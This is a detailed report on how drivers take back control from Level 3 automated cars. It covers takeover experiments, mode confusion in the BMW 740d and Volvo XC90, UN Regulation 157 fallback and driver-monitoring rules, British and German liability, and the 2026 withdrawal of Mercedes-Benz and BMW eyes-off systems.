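Thirty-eight people took part in the test, in a simulator in Munich. They played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove them through a town at 50 km/h, past a series of zebra crossings. At two out of five crossings, pedestrians stepped out from behind a bus stop or a lorry. In one drive, a monitoring request came 12 seconds before the crossing, followed by a takeover request 5 seconds before it if the driver needed one. In another drive, drivers got only the takeover request, also 5 seconds before the crossing.

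| Average result at crossings with pedestrians | Monitoring request, then takeover request | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Hand on the wheel | 0.38 seconds before the takeover request | 2.64 seconds after it |
| First braking | 1.86 seconds after the request | 2.30 seconds after it |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.83 seconds | 2.56 seconds |

The monitoring request gave drivers 0.44 seconds more braking time. Lu and colleagues calculate that, at 8 metres per second squared, this takes another 13 km/h off the car's speed, which could decide whether a pedestrian survives. Drivers braked unnecessarily at only one of 114 crossings without pedestrians. They also rated the work as easier with the monitoring request, and 31 of the 38 preferred it.

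The comparison favours the monitoring request in one respect, because it gave drivers 12 seconds' notice that something might happen, while the takeover request alone gave them 5. A plain takeover request 12 seconds ahead might have prepared them just as well, but it would have made them drive across every crossing, when most were empty. A monitoring request interrupts the driver's game for only a few seconds, so the car can issue one on weak evidence, such as a map that marks a crossing or a junction, without having detected anything. At 130 km/h, a car travels 433 metres in 12 seconds, which is well beyond the range of the laser scanner in Volvo's 2015 design. A map can mark places that far ahead, but it will not include a load that fell off a lorry a minute ago.

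In a final drive, the car issued the monitoring request at a crossing but then failed to ask the driver to take over when pedestrians appeared. Three of the 38 drivers hit them, even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request, although the researchers had told everyone that it would come only if the car detected the danger. The other 35 braked in time, but harder than before and later, starting on average 2.37 seconds after the first pedestrian came into view, compared with 1.82 seconds the second time they had received a request. The smallest time to collision fell from 2.91 seconds to 1.98.

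This resembles what happened to the drivers who watched their Volvo run into a balloon car. Lu and colleagues describe the monitoring request as a temporary step down from Level 3 to Level 2, and for those seconds the driver has the weaknesses of anyone supervising automation. Participants had learned to respond to the request rather than to the pedestrian. Each request that proves necessary strengthens this habit, while repeated unnecessary requests lead people to stop looking up, an effect known as crying wolf. The experiment lasted about 90 minutes, too short to show how a commuter would treat the hundredth request at the same empty crossing.

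### Switching off on purpose

A car must also confirm that the driver means to take over. If any touch counted, a knee against the wheel could end the automation while the driver was still reading, and nobody would be driving. Volvo's designs therefore required a deliberate act, such as pulling two paddles or holding down two buttons at once.

Drivers are less likely to perform a deliberate action by accident, but more likely to perform it incorrectly. In Volvo's roadworks test, some drivers clicked the buttons instead of holding them and so left the automation running, which is safer than switching it off by accident.

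The Dutch research institute TNO found another incomplete handover in a car on sale to the public. The Dutch government is considering whether approval of new cars should include an assessment of how car and driver interact, and it wanted to know whether the SOTIF standard could help. SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", deals with dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. For *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) studied the owner's manual of a BMW 740d, diagrammed every change between driving modes, and looked for points where a driver might misunderstand the car. They then drove the car on public roads around Düsseldorf, working from a list of 38 test items.

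The BMW has a Level 3 system called Personal Pilot, which works in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h. In one test, the queue began to move off only a few seconds after the system came on, and the system prompted the driver to take over. He saw the gap ahead opening and pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond. He was touching the wheel only lightly, and in this mode the pedals have no effect unless the driver is gripping the wheel. Once he gripped it, he could drive away.

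The BMW was following United Nations Regulation 157, under which pressing the accelerator ends the automation only if the driver is also holding the wheel. This prevents a driver who stretches a leg while watching a film from ending the automation by accident. But the driver in the test had good reason to press only the accelerator, since the car was already in the middle of its lane and the only problem was the growing gap. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could respond to the pedal with a sound that tells the driver to grip the wheel as well. This would be inexpensive and would keep the protection against accidental presses. Other drivers in the same tests had no trouble, because the traffic did not require them to use either pedal and taking the wheel was the obvious response.

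Level 2 systems have the opposite problem, because a touch on a pedal can switch them off. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) studied how 16 ordinary drivers coped with a Volvo XC90 that offered both Level 2 and Level 3 on a highway in Gothenburg. They could drive by hand, use Level 2, or at certain points switch to Level 3, which was simulated by a hidden person driving from the back seat.

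Three participants accidentally switched off the Level 2 system a total of six times, by braking or by pressing the accelerator for too long. They noticed only after a while and did not understand why it had switched off. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

### One car with several modes

Handover is difficult partly because the same control does different things in different modes. TNO's notes describe one example, the BMW's accelerator.

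| Mode of the BMW 740d | Driver's job | What the accelerator does |
|---|---|---|
| Distance Control (Level 1) | Steer and watch | Overrides the system |
| Assisted Driving Mode (Level 2) | Hold the wheel and watch | Overrides the system |
| Assisted Driving Mode Plus (Level 2) | Watch, hands free | Suspends distance control until the driver releases the pedal |
| Personal Pilot (Level 3) | Be ready to take over | Nothing, unless the driver grips the wheel |

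A driver who is wrong about which mode the car is in may press a pedal and get an unexpected result. Van der Ploeg and colleagues attribute mode confusion to drivers misreading what the car is doing, not knowing how it works, or not understanding what its limits mean for safety.

The testers encountered examples of all three. The manual states that the car offers Assisted Driving Mode Plus automatically when conditions allow, so they expected it to switch itself on. The car showed only that the mode was ready, and the testers wondered why nothing happened until they found that they had to let go of the wheel. The display message said they could rest their hands comfortably near the wheel, but not that they had to take them off it. The manual also states that green lights on the steering wheel rim come on in both Level 2 modes, but they never did, even though the testers had turned this setting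 on.

On another drive, with traffic moving at about 25 km/h, the car detected roadworks and displayed a message that Personal Pilot would end soon, with no countdown. A loud alert and flashing lights followed. The driver happened to be watching the road and took over promptly. A driver who was reading might have missed the message, or taken "soon" to mean half a minute. The 60-second countdown in Volvo's 2015 design would at least have shown how much time was left.

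Drivers often cannot tell when automated driving is about to end. The manual lists more than 30 conditions for Personal Pilot, including a dry road, mobile phone reception, enough washer fluid for the sensors and a vehicle in front at the right distance. A takeover request caused by a lost phone signal will seem to the driver to have no cause.

TNO staff did the testing, and the report gives neither the number of drivers nor the error rate. It therefore shows that these misunderstandings can happen in a car that complies with the rules, but not how often they happen to owners, few of whom study the manual as closely as the testers did.

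Kim and colleagues counted errors among people more like ordinary customers, after explaining the systems to them much as a dealer might. Each participant drove for about 45 minutes and tried two versions of the display.

| What happened | Times observed | Drivers involved |
|---|---|---|
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 of 16 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 of 16 |
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 of 16 |
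| Did not know which mode was active after a takeover | 3 | 3 of 16 |

Drivers also tried 19 times to switch on Level 3 where it was not available. The paper gives the number of people who did this as four in one place and 15 in another, so it is unclear whether a few drivers kept trying or nearly everyone tried once. Sixteen of the attempts happened with one display and three with the other. The researchers attributed the attempts to trial and error, because neither the displays nor the interviews suggested a reason for the difference. The difference is large enough to take seriously, though the study was not designed to compare the displays.

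Taking hands off the wheel in Level 2 is the most important error here, although it does not always mean the driver is confused. In two of the 11 cases, the drivers' hands hovered near the wheel, as if they were testing what the car could do. In the other nine, the drivers let go completely and may have believed they were in Level 3. Keeping hands on the wheel in Level 3 is harmless, but one driver who did so reported still trying to work out the difference between the systems.

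The three drivers who were confused after a takeover were confused only at the first request. Two had been using Level 2 before they switched to Level 3 and expected the car to return to it, but it went back to manual driving, as the BMW does. A driver with that expectation may wait for steering assistance that is no longer there. Returning to Level 2 is also dangerous, because a driver who feels the car steering may think Level 3 is still on. Kim and colleagues want the car to follow one rule every time so that drivers can learn it. Manual driving seems the safer choice, because a driver will quickly notice that the car is not steering.

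People who have just heard the rules may still get them wrong because they infer the rules from the car's behaviour. In an earlier study, summarised by Kim and colleagues, Novakazi and others interviewed people after road drives with a hidden driver. Many judged their responsibility by how much the car seemed to control and how well it did so. When a Level 2 car drove smoothly and kept its lane, some wrongly concluded that they were not responsible for driving. On this account, a better Level 2 system makes that mistake more likely. This fits Volvo's track test, in which high-trust drivers expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

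Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, reach a similar conclusion from what appear to be the same 16 drivers. Drivers made errors with both displays, and the researchers found that preconceptions about the system were a major cause. They argue that carmakers should not rely on interface design alone. The sample is too small to settle the matter, and both displays were prototypes, so a better one might have prevented more errors.

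Adding a sound does not necessarily help. In a road study of a Tesla by Wilson and others, drivers missed an accidental switch-off even though a sound accompanied the change on the display. They more often noticed from the car's behaviour, for example when it failed to slow down. Mica Endsley recorded six months of driving a Tesla Model S, in which the lever for cruise control and automatic steering sat directly below the indicator lever. On several occasions the car sped up when she had meant to change lane. Moving the lever is an easy fix that removes this error for every driver, however little they know about the system.

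Training has also reduced errors in several experiments, but Audi found that a carmaker cannot guarantee that every buyer is trained. Another remedy is to offer fewer modes. In a simulator study by Feldhütter and others, people who switched between Level 2 and Level 3 lost track of the mode more often than people who had only Level 2. Volvo's old preference for driving that is either supervised or unsupervised, with nothing in between, would prevent some of these mistakes. But most eyes-off systems work only on certain roads, and carmakers sell them in cars that also have Level 2 for everywhere else. The BMW has both, plus a hands-free version of Level 2.

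Regulators who want to set a limit on mode confusion will struggle to measure it. A slow or clumsy takeover may come from confusion, but equally from tiredness or distraction. In *Who is driving*, a study by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, de Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct method. They built mock-ups of two commercially available cars in a virtual-reality simulator, paused the drive and asked participants which mode was on. According to TNO, the method is promising. It separates confusion from slowness, but the question prompts people to check the mode, so their answers may overstate how aware they were a moment earlier.

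### What a camera can tell about readiness

A car could avoid some of these problems if it detected whether its driver was able to take over. The BMW's Personal Pilot works only if the driver is belted, sitting upright and not wearing gloves, and if the steering wheel has no cover. Its camera must also detect that the driver is able to resume driving. In TNO's tests, the car prevented testers from moving the seat during automated driving, and unfastening the belt ended the mode.

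These checks deal with physical readiness, which a car can assess fairly well and partly enforce. A camera can detect a laptop or a reclined body much more reliably than it can assess a driver's understanding. The checks would have prevented some of what happened in Nottingham, where people reclined their seats, balanced laptops in front of the wheel and had to take off reading glasses before they could drive. Those drivers needed time to clear the space around them, as people holding a device do.

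Understanding is harder to detect because a driver who understands the situation appears the same as one who has merely looked up. The three drivers who hit the pedestrians in Munich would have counted as ready by the Nottingham researchers' definition, since they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

Heart rate and skin conductance might add signs of mental effort or stress. But effort has many causes, and van der Ploeg and colleagues warn that the instruments can be obtrusive enough to change how people behave. A driver who is calm because the road is clear may also give much the same readings as one who is calm because they wrongly believe the car is still driving.

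A camera is therefore better at detecting that a driver is not ready to take over than at confirming that they are. If it detects closed eyes, an empty seat or a book in front of the face, the car can warn the driver early or refuse to start the automation. Open eyes facing forwards show only that one obstacle to a safe takeover is absent. Adaptive time budgets have the same limit because they depend on the same signals.

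A car could also test whether the driver is paying attention at the moment of the handover. The United Nations regulation already requires this when a driver takes back control just by holding the wheel. A stricter system could keep driving until the driver had looked at the road for several seconds and checked both mirrors. This would stop some drivers from switching the automation off before they have seen what is around them. But it would also delay drivers who have spotted a danger the car has missed, so firm steering or braking would have to override the test. The car would also have to be able to keep driving safely, or stop, however long the driver took to get ready.

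## When the driver does not respond: the car's fallback, the rules and liability

Some drivers will never be ready to take over, as they may have fallen deeply asleep or had a stroke while the car was driving. The car then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reduce the danger. The better it does this, the less it depends on the driver, which is why Volvo emphasised the manoeuvre so much.

A car could meet J3016's definition of Level 3 without a meaningful fallback. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is stricter and requires every car approved under it to be able to stop itself if nobody takes over.

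### Stop here, or pull over first

The regulation requires the car to stop in the place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances. Its examples include a hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. A car that cannot change lanes by itself has to stop in its current lane.

The danger depends mostly on the speed of the traffic behind. A driver doing 130 km/h realises from 100 metres away that the car ahead is stationary, takes a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver needs 117 metres to stop, and so hits the car at about 60 km/h. If the same driver were doing 60 km/h, they would stop in 34 metres. The San Antonio crash shows what a stationary car on a fast road can lead to, although the Honda there had not stopped itself.

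Pulling over is also risky, because the car must cross one or more lanes with nobody checking the mirrors, perhaps after a sensor has failed. The regulation therefore allows a lane change during the manoeuvre only if it reduces the overall risk. The car must signal, and it must not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared. If its sensors detect no vehicle behind, the car must assume that one is approaching from just beyond their range at 30 km/h over the speed limit, up to 160 km/h.

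By these figures, an early lane change is much easier than a late one. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car moving to a slower lane at 100 km/h needs about 58 metres clear behind it, if the other driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins. If the car has already slowed to 60 km/h, it needs about 124 metres. Yet the car should normally wait 3 seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it changes lane, and braking at the usual maximum of 4 metres per second squared for that long would slow it from 100 km/h to 57 km/h. A sensibly designed car would brake gently until it had changed lane.

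Some roads also have nowhere to pull over. Parts of England's motorway network use the former hard shoulder as an ordinary lane, with emergency areas at intervals. If a hard shoulder is too narrow, the regulation lets the car stop with its wheels on the lane marking.

Once the car has stopped, it must keep its hazard lights on and must not move off by itself. The driver cannot use the automation again until they restart the engine. This stops a sleepy driver from turning the automation back on and going back to sleep.

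### What the car must handle unaided

While the system is on, the car must "manage all situations including failures" and must not cause any crash that its maker could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Where the regulation sets no specific test, the car must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

Some requirements are more exact. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, provided that nobody has just cut into the gap. At 60 km/h that gap must be at least 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds. When a slower vehicle does cut in, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision if:

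time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

The first term is the shortest time to collision at which constant braking of 6 metres per second squared can remove the closing speed before impact, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the car's delay in responding. If the closing speed is 10 metres per second, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of about 12 metres. The regulation does not expect the driver to react in that time, which would be impossible for someone looking up from a film.

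The duty is weaker for people on foot. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view. At higher speeds, it only needs ways to reduce the chance of a collision. Pedestrians are rare on motorways, but someone whose car has just broken down may be standing on one.

The regulation does not require a car to avoid every crash, but it forbids the system to switch itself off when it cannot avoid one. A manufacturer therefore cannot comply by having the car hand control back to the driver half a second before impact.

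If the brakes fail or the car loses power, it need not wait the usual 10 seconds before it begins to stop. It may then no longer meet the regulation's requirements, and only has to aim to allow a safe handover. The regulation allows this because such failures should be very rare. The driver may matter most in these cases, which Volvo meant to cover with a second braking system.

### Checking that somebody is there

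The regulation requires the car to check on the driver continuously, because a car that checked only when trouble arose would sometimes detect too late that the driver was asleep. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, the car issues a takeover request.

Detecting sleep takes longer. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls, have shown in the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. It then gives a warning, and if the driver has not reacted within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. The table shows the timeline for a driver who falls asleep, assuming the car takes the longest time the rules allow for each check and then begins its stop as early as they permit.

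| Time since the car last had its two signs | What the car does | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Starts a distinctive warning | 500 metres | 1,080 metres |
| 45 seconds | Issues a takeover request | 750 metres | 1,630 metres |
| 49 seconds | Steps up the request and adds a vibration | 820 metres | 1,770 metres |
| 55 seconds | May begin to stop | 920 metres | 1,990 metres |

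A car with a good camera could notice closed eyes much sooner. A car could also wait longer than 55 seconds before stopping, because the regulation sets only the earliest moment for the stop. It could travel two kilometres with a sleeping driver, but it is still driving itself, so the delay matters only if it also meets something it cannot handle.

### From 60 to 130 km/h

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendment that raised the speed limit dates from June 2022 and took effect in January 2023. Faster cars have to detect obstacles from further away. Stopping from 60 km/h takes 28 metres at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the rate above which the regulation counts braking as an emergency. Stopping from 130 km/h at the same rate takes 130 metres, but the laser scanner in Audi's A8 had a range of only 80 metres. A manufacturer must base the top speed it declares on how far ahead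 its sensors can reliably detect things.

A car that drives no faster than 60 km/h is not required to be able to change lanes. This is reasonable if the traffic around it is equally slow, but when a jam clears, that traffic may be going much faster.

The amendment did not lengthen the 10 seconds. Drivers probably need no more time to put down a phone at 130 km/h than at 60, but they take over in faster traffic, where a mistake does more harm.

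### The insurers' objection

In 2020 the British government asked whether it should allow these systems on its motorways and treat them in law as self-driving. Thatcham Research, a car safety centre funded by insurers, and the Association of British Insurers said it should not. They argued mainly that a car relying on the driver to take back control offers assisted driving, and that calling it automated would encourage people to misuse it. They also wanted cars to be able to move themselves out of a live lane to a safe place, and doubted that the systems would handle debris or a lane closed by an overhead sign as well as an alert driver would. The Department for Transport had itself questioned whether 10 seconds was enough for a safe handover.

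The government replied in April 2021 that an approved car could count as self-driving as long as no evidence suggested otherwise. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car had to be able to drive itself safely in at least some circumstances without anyone needing to monitor it. A car that drives itself in a motorway jam and alerts its driver to take over when the jam ends can pass that test. Carmakers also said automation would prevent many crashes that human error now causes, though their figures were forecasts.

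Both sides had a point, because they meant different things by relying on the driver. If another vehicle cuts in, an approved car must avoid it without the driver's help, so it does not rely on the driver to prevent an imminent crash. It does rely on the driver to avoid being left stationary on a motorway. The amended regulation meets the demand for a car that can leave its lane, but only for systems that go faster than 60 km/h. The slower systems that the insurers first objected to may still stop in their lane.

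The worry about names was also well founded, because drivers already tend to judge their responsibility by how well the car drives, and a government label could strengthen that habit. Parliament later addressed this in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which restricts the terms companies may use to market cars not authorised as self-driving.

### Who is responsible at each stage

The law on Level 3 crashes separates compensating the victim from punishing whoever was at fault, so it is less simple than the common claim, made by S&P Global among others, that the manufacturer is liable. In Germany and Great Britain, compensation starts with the car's insurer.

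| Stage | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving | The car's keeper is liable to victims, and the keeper's insurer pays. A driver who used the system as intended has a defence | The insurer pays. The person in the seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives |
| A takeover request is in progress | The driver must take over "without undue delay" | The protection from prosecution continues until the person takes control or the time runs out |
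| The driver has taken over | Ordinary rules for drivers | Ordinary rules for drivers |
| Nobody has responded | The driver may be at fault for the delay | The protection ends, though the car must still deal safely with the situation |

Under German law, whoever switches on the system is the driver, even while the car is driving itself. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, allows this driver to turn away from the traffic but requires them to stay alert enough to take over when the car signals, or when it is obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Courts will have to decide what counts as obvious to a driver who is watching television. The Act does not specify how many seconds the driver has to take over. The 2017 amendment also doubled the maximum compensation for crashes under automation, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. An insurer that has paid can try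 to recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

Britain's 2024 Act calls the person in the seat the user-in-charge. The company behind the system must satisfy the government that the system is safe, and can face penalties if the car drives badly. A takeover request starts a fixed transition period under the Act, which must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control. The user is protected from prosecution for the car's driving until the period ends or the user takes over, which settles the question Audi could not answer in 2017. The government has aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet applied it to a real handover.

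Under either law, responsibility transfers instantly, but drivers regain their awareness gradually. Suppose a driver takes the wheel 4 seconds after a request and, 2 seconds later, hits a car merging from the side. The driver was in control, so the ordinary rules apply. But drivers on the Gothenburg ring road took about 15 seconds to regain their usual level of attention. A court could ask what a careful person could have noticed in 2 seconds, or whether the car should have called the driver sooner. The data recorder can show when the car made the request and when control passed, but not what the driver had understood.

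American law is less settled. According to a law journal article cited in a February 2026 Reuters report, carried by TimesLIVE, responsibility for a Level 3 crash is murky, and the technology may never reach the market without a quick regulatory solution. Volvo's 2015 promise to accept full liability would have spared its customers much of this dispute over responsibility.

### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot

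In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz became the first carmaker to meet the requirements of Regulation 157, and it began selling its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the system at first worked in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h and later reached 95 km/h. Even the faster version was slower than most cars on a flowing autobahn. According to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*, it is hard to imagine anybody wanting to cross Germany at that speed, even while watching a good film.

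The American version had tighter limits. According to Thubron's *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles*, it worked only in daylight, clear weather and heavy traffic, at speeds below 40 mph, on approved freeways in California and Nevada without roadworks. Drivers could play games on the central screen but could not nap or move their seats, and a camera checked that they were ready to respond. Drivers paid $2,500 a year on top of the price of the equipment.

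BMW offered Personal Pilot, which was limited to 60 km/h, in the 7 Series. S&P Global reports that the German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and switched off regularly, which disappointed customers. Each time, the driver had to stop what they were doing and drive, so even safe handovers made the product less valuable.

In 2026 both companies dropped their systems from the models that had carried them. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, as Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reported, and out of the revised EQS. BMW is removing Personal Pilot from the revised 7 Series. The companies' explanations are mostly about money:

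- Mercedes-Benz cited lukewarm demand and high production costs. A spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said it did not want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers when a better one was two or three years away.
- Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that a company that is too early has to "work on what the customer really wants". The remark appears in Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*.
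- BMW called its system expensive to develop and to keep within the rules, according to Interia. Its development chief, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable.

Mercedes-Benz had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied Drive Pilot's laser sensor, because, like Volvo, it found that Luminar had not met its obligations. Jacobs thinks this limited any expansion of the system.

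Neither company is reported to have withdrawn its system because of a crash or because drivers failed to take over. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* lists the handover among the reasons, but attributes that concern to experts in general. The lack of reported safety problems is only weak evidence that the handovers were safe, because reports on the withdrawals describe sales as low without giving a number. It is therefore unknown how many kilometres the cars drove or how many takeover requests their owners received.

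The manufacturers limited their systems to slow traffic, good weather and approved roads because those conditions were the safest and the companies would have to answer for failures. These limits made the handover manageable, but they also helped make the product unattractive, because few people want to pay thousands of euros for a system that works only in those conditions. The same would have been true of Audi's traffic jam pilot.

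Reports conflict on whether Mercedes-Benz has given up on Level 3. Perez reports that the company will skip it and go straight to Level 4, which Burzer expects in its production cars some time after 2030. Auto.cz, which also cites more recent statements, reports that the company is still working on a Level 3 successor that would reach 130 km/h and handle more kinds of weather. In October, Burzer discussed such a system as a possible step in the next few years but gave no date. Because several statements support Auto.cz's account, Mercedes-Benz is more likely to have paused Level 3 than abandoned it.

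### Whether Level 3 is worth building

Other carmakers are still planning eyes-off cars. TimesLIVE names Ford, General Motors and Honda, and Ford wants to put its system in affordable electric models. Doug Field, who led Ford's work on electric vehicles and software, said the company could start saving drivers time immediately. Competition from China is also growing. The Chinese government first approved a car with Level 3 capability in December 2025.

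Supporters can argue that the first systems failed because they did so little. A car that drives itself at 130 km/h on most motorways would give commuters and people on long journeys hours to themselves. S&P Global expects supervised systems to grow much faster than Level 3 until 2030, but thinks cheaper sensors, better computers and new development tools will make later Level 3 programmes more viable than the first.

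Critics doubt both the economics of Level 3 and the handover. Developing a Level 3 motorway system could cost up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities, according to a McKinsey survey cited by Reuters. "We don't know if Level 3 ever makes financial sense", said Paul Thomas, head of the supplier Bosch's North American business. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its own system over cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand. John Krafcik, a former head of the robotaxi company Waymo, thinks that neither carmakers nor customers have found the effort worthwhile. He has long been committed to the rival approach, since Waymo sells rides in Level 4 cars, which never hand control to the passenger.

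Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues against the handover. A Level 3 car has to recognise that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving for at least 6 seconds, and probably much longer. At 130 km/h, a car travels 217 metres in 6 seconds. An engineer who has built a car that can do this and then pull over has already done much of the work for Level 4. Smith thinks it would make more sense to allow Level 4 in enough conditions for people to find it useful.

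The driver may still be worth having. Suppose, as an invented example, that a car meets something beyond its limits once in 1,000 hours of motorway driving, and that the driver fails to respond to one request in 100. With a driver, the car has to stop by itself once in 100,000 hours. Without one, it has to stop once in 1,000 hours, leaving a hundred times as many cars at the roadside or in a lane. The driver then mainly prevents inconvenient and risky stops, while the car prevents collisions. This works only if the car can handle an emergency without the driver, which brings Level 3 close to what Volvo asked for in 2015. That requirement also makes the car expensive, which is the critics' other complaint.

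### The next regulation

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle regulation forum adopted broader rules for automated cars, which The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the technical text together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China is also writing mandatory national standards for Levels 3 and 4, with more user training and information to prevent misuse.

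A companion text, Regulation 185, sets out how to approve such cars. The United Nations (2026) told governments that it would count as adopted unless they blocked it within six months. It should take effect in January 2027, and carmakers could use it instead of the older rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under Regulation 185.

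Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, already want to tighten the handover rules in Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their October 2026 proposal, the car would have to bring itself to a safe state instead of calling the driver if there was too little time for a safe handover. It would also have to bring itself to a safe state if the driver was not properly engaged when the time ran out. To count as engaged, the driver would have to be physically able to work the controls, be looking at the parts of the scene that matter for driving, and have responded appropriately to the handover.

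These changes would address drivers switching off the automation without looking up, as some did on the Gothenburg ring road. Another change would have the car hand over control gradually and allow it to take some back if the driver was driving badly. That could help in the first few seconds, when drivers react late and clumsily, but if the car misjudged a sharp swerve, it might resist a driver who was avoiding an obstacle. The working group had the proposals before it in Sydney from 6 to 9 October and plans to meet again in The Hague in December.

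## How handovers are tested, and how far the results carry

The latest proposals to regulators would require a car to detect whether its driver is ready to take over. To write such a rule well, regulators need to know how people behave when a car prompts them to drive. The evidence comes from simulators, test tracks, supervised drives on public roads and customers' own cars. More controlled experiments are usually less like ordinary driving, so researchers can't answer every question with one method.

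### Control against realism

| Method | What researchers control | What it cannot reproduce | Takeover times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | Almost everything, including a crash ahead at the same moment for every driver | Physical danger, the full forces of braking and turning, months of habit | Slower than on the road in research that compared them |
| Wizard-of-Oz car on a test track | The hazard, the notice and the behaviour of the car ahead | Other traffic, real danger, months of habit | Longer than the simulator average in Volvo's tests, partly because drivers had to hold down two buttons |
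| Wizard-of-Oz or prototype car in traffic | The route and usually the moment of the request | Emergencies, driving alone, months of habit | Short for trained testers, longer for newcomers |
| Customers' own cars | Very little | A fair comparison, or what the driver was thinking | Largely unknown for Level 3 |

A simulator can safely put a wrecked lorry in front of every participant. However, Pipkorn explains in her thesis that simulators show which of two conditions is worse more reliably than they show the size of the difference. Car designers can therefore trust the finding that holding a phone slows a takeover, but should not rely on the exact delay.

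Simulator times can be too long or too short, so they can't be corrected by a fixed amount. People who cannot get hurt may wait longer before acting, but they may also be quicker than a bored commuter because they know the researchers have probably planned something for the next hour. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite research in which people responded faster on the road than in simulators, and other studies in which they became faster with each ride. The untrained drivers in San Francisco, however, took considerably longer than practised ones.

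On a test track, drivers feel the car move and have to steer round an obstacle that looks real. But once the balloon car has appeared, a participant will expect another, so Volvo's researchers got only one useful result from each half-hour drive. The hidden driver may also make the automation seem better than it is. Audi's prototype often dropped out in real traffic, whereas a skilled human can drive smoothly for 30 minutes, so participants may trust the test car more than they would trust an early automated car.

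Tests on public roads include real traffic, but researchers cannot stage emergencies there. On the Gothenburg ring road, only 7 per cent of the requests to take over led drivers to put a foot on the brake within 10 seconds, because they had nothing to brake for. The drives therefore show how people resume ordinary driving, but not how they handle a hazard. Streubel (2020), describing the study's design, notes that the hidden driver could drive for only a limited time, so the researchers had to alternate automated and manual stretches. Such an experiment cannot easily show how three hours of automation affects a driver.

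The people who run a Wizard-of-Oz test can also affect the results. In the Dutch trial, the eight assessors received 54 ordinary requests and 34 urgent ones, and took over another 43 times without a request. One experimenter issued ordinary requests relatively often. Three others more often let a situation escalate, for example as the gap ahead grew, and their participants took over unprompted many times. Differences in traffic may explain some of this, but the number of "voluntary" takeovers partly reflects how patient the experimenter was. The assessors, who judge other people's driving for a living, also watched the road most of the time, which few customers would do.

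Researchers can study the effects of real danger and months of habit only in customers' own cars, and they need a large fleet to record enough rare events. But they cannot choose what data they get. Wang and Zhou's recordings of Level 2 takeovers, for example, leave out drivers who never intervened. There is far less data on Level 3, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold few of their systems before dropping them.

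### Are takeover experiments a convenience?

De Winter, Stanton and Eisma criticise much of this work, including their own, in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (2021). They say that a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues set a pattern that at least 200 experiments have followed. A participant does something distracting while the car drives, a warning sounds, and the participant has 5 to 7 seconds to avoid an obstacle. The three researchers argue that most of these experiments bear little resemblance to real automated driving and persist largely because they are easy to run and publish.

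At 120 km/h, a car that gives the driver 7 seconds' notice of an obstacle must detect it from 233 metres away. The critics doubt that sensors can do this reliably, and ask why a car that could do it would hand the problem to a person. Their question is reasonable, since such a car could stop in 139 metres by braking at only 4 metres per second squared.

Some researchers think the experiments assume the wrong kind of failure. A study of 159,840 occasions when prototypes in the United States switched out of automated driving found that the safety driver had initiated about three-quarters of them. But 93 per cent of the takeover times published from laboratory experiments followed a request from the car. A car that misses an obstacle cannot warn the driver, and few researchers had studied such silent failures.

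The critics say the short time budget suits researchers. With less than 5 seconds, some participants crash and their data become hard to use, while with much more than 7, response times vary so widely that the effect being studied is harder to detect. Sessions are also short, averaging 51 minutes of driving per participant, including practice. Participants often took over several times in that period, so they had little opportunity to get drowsy.

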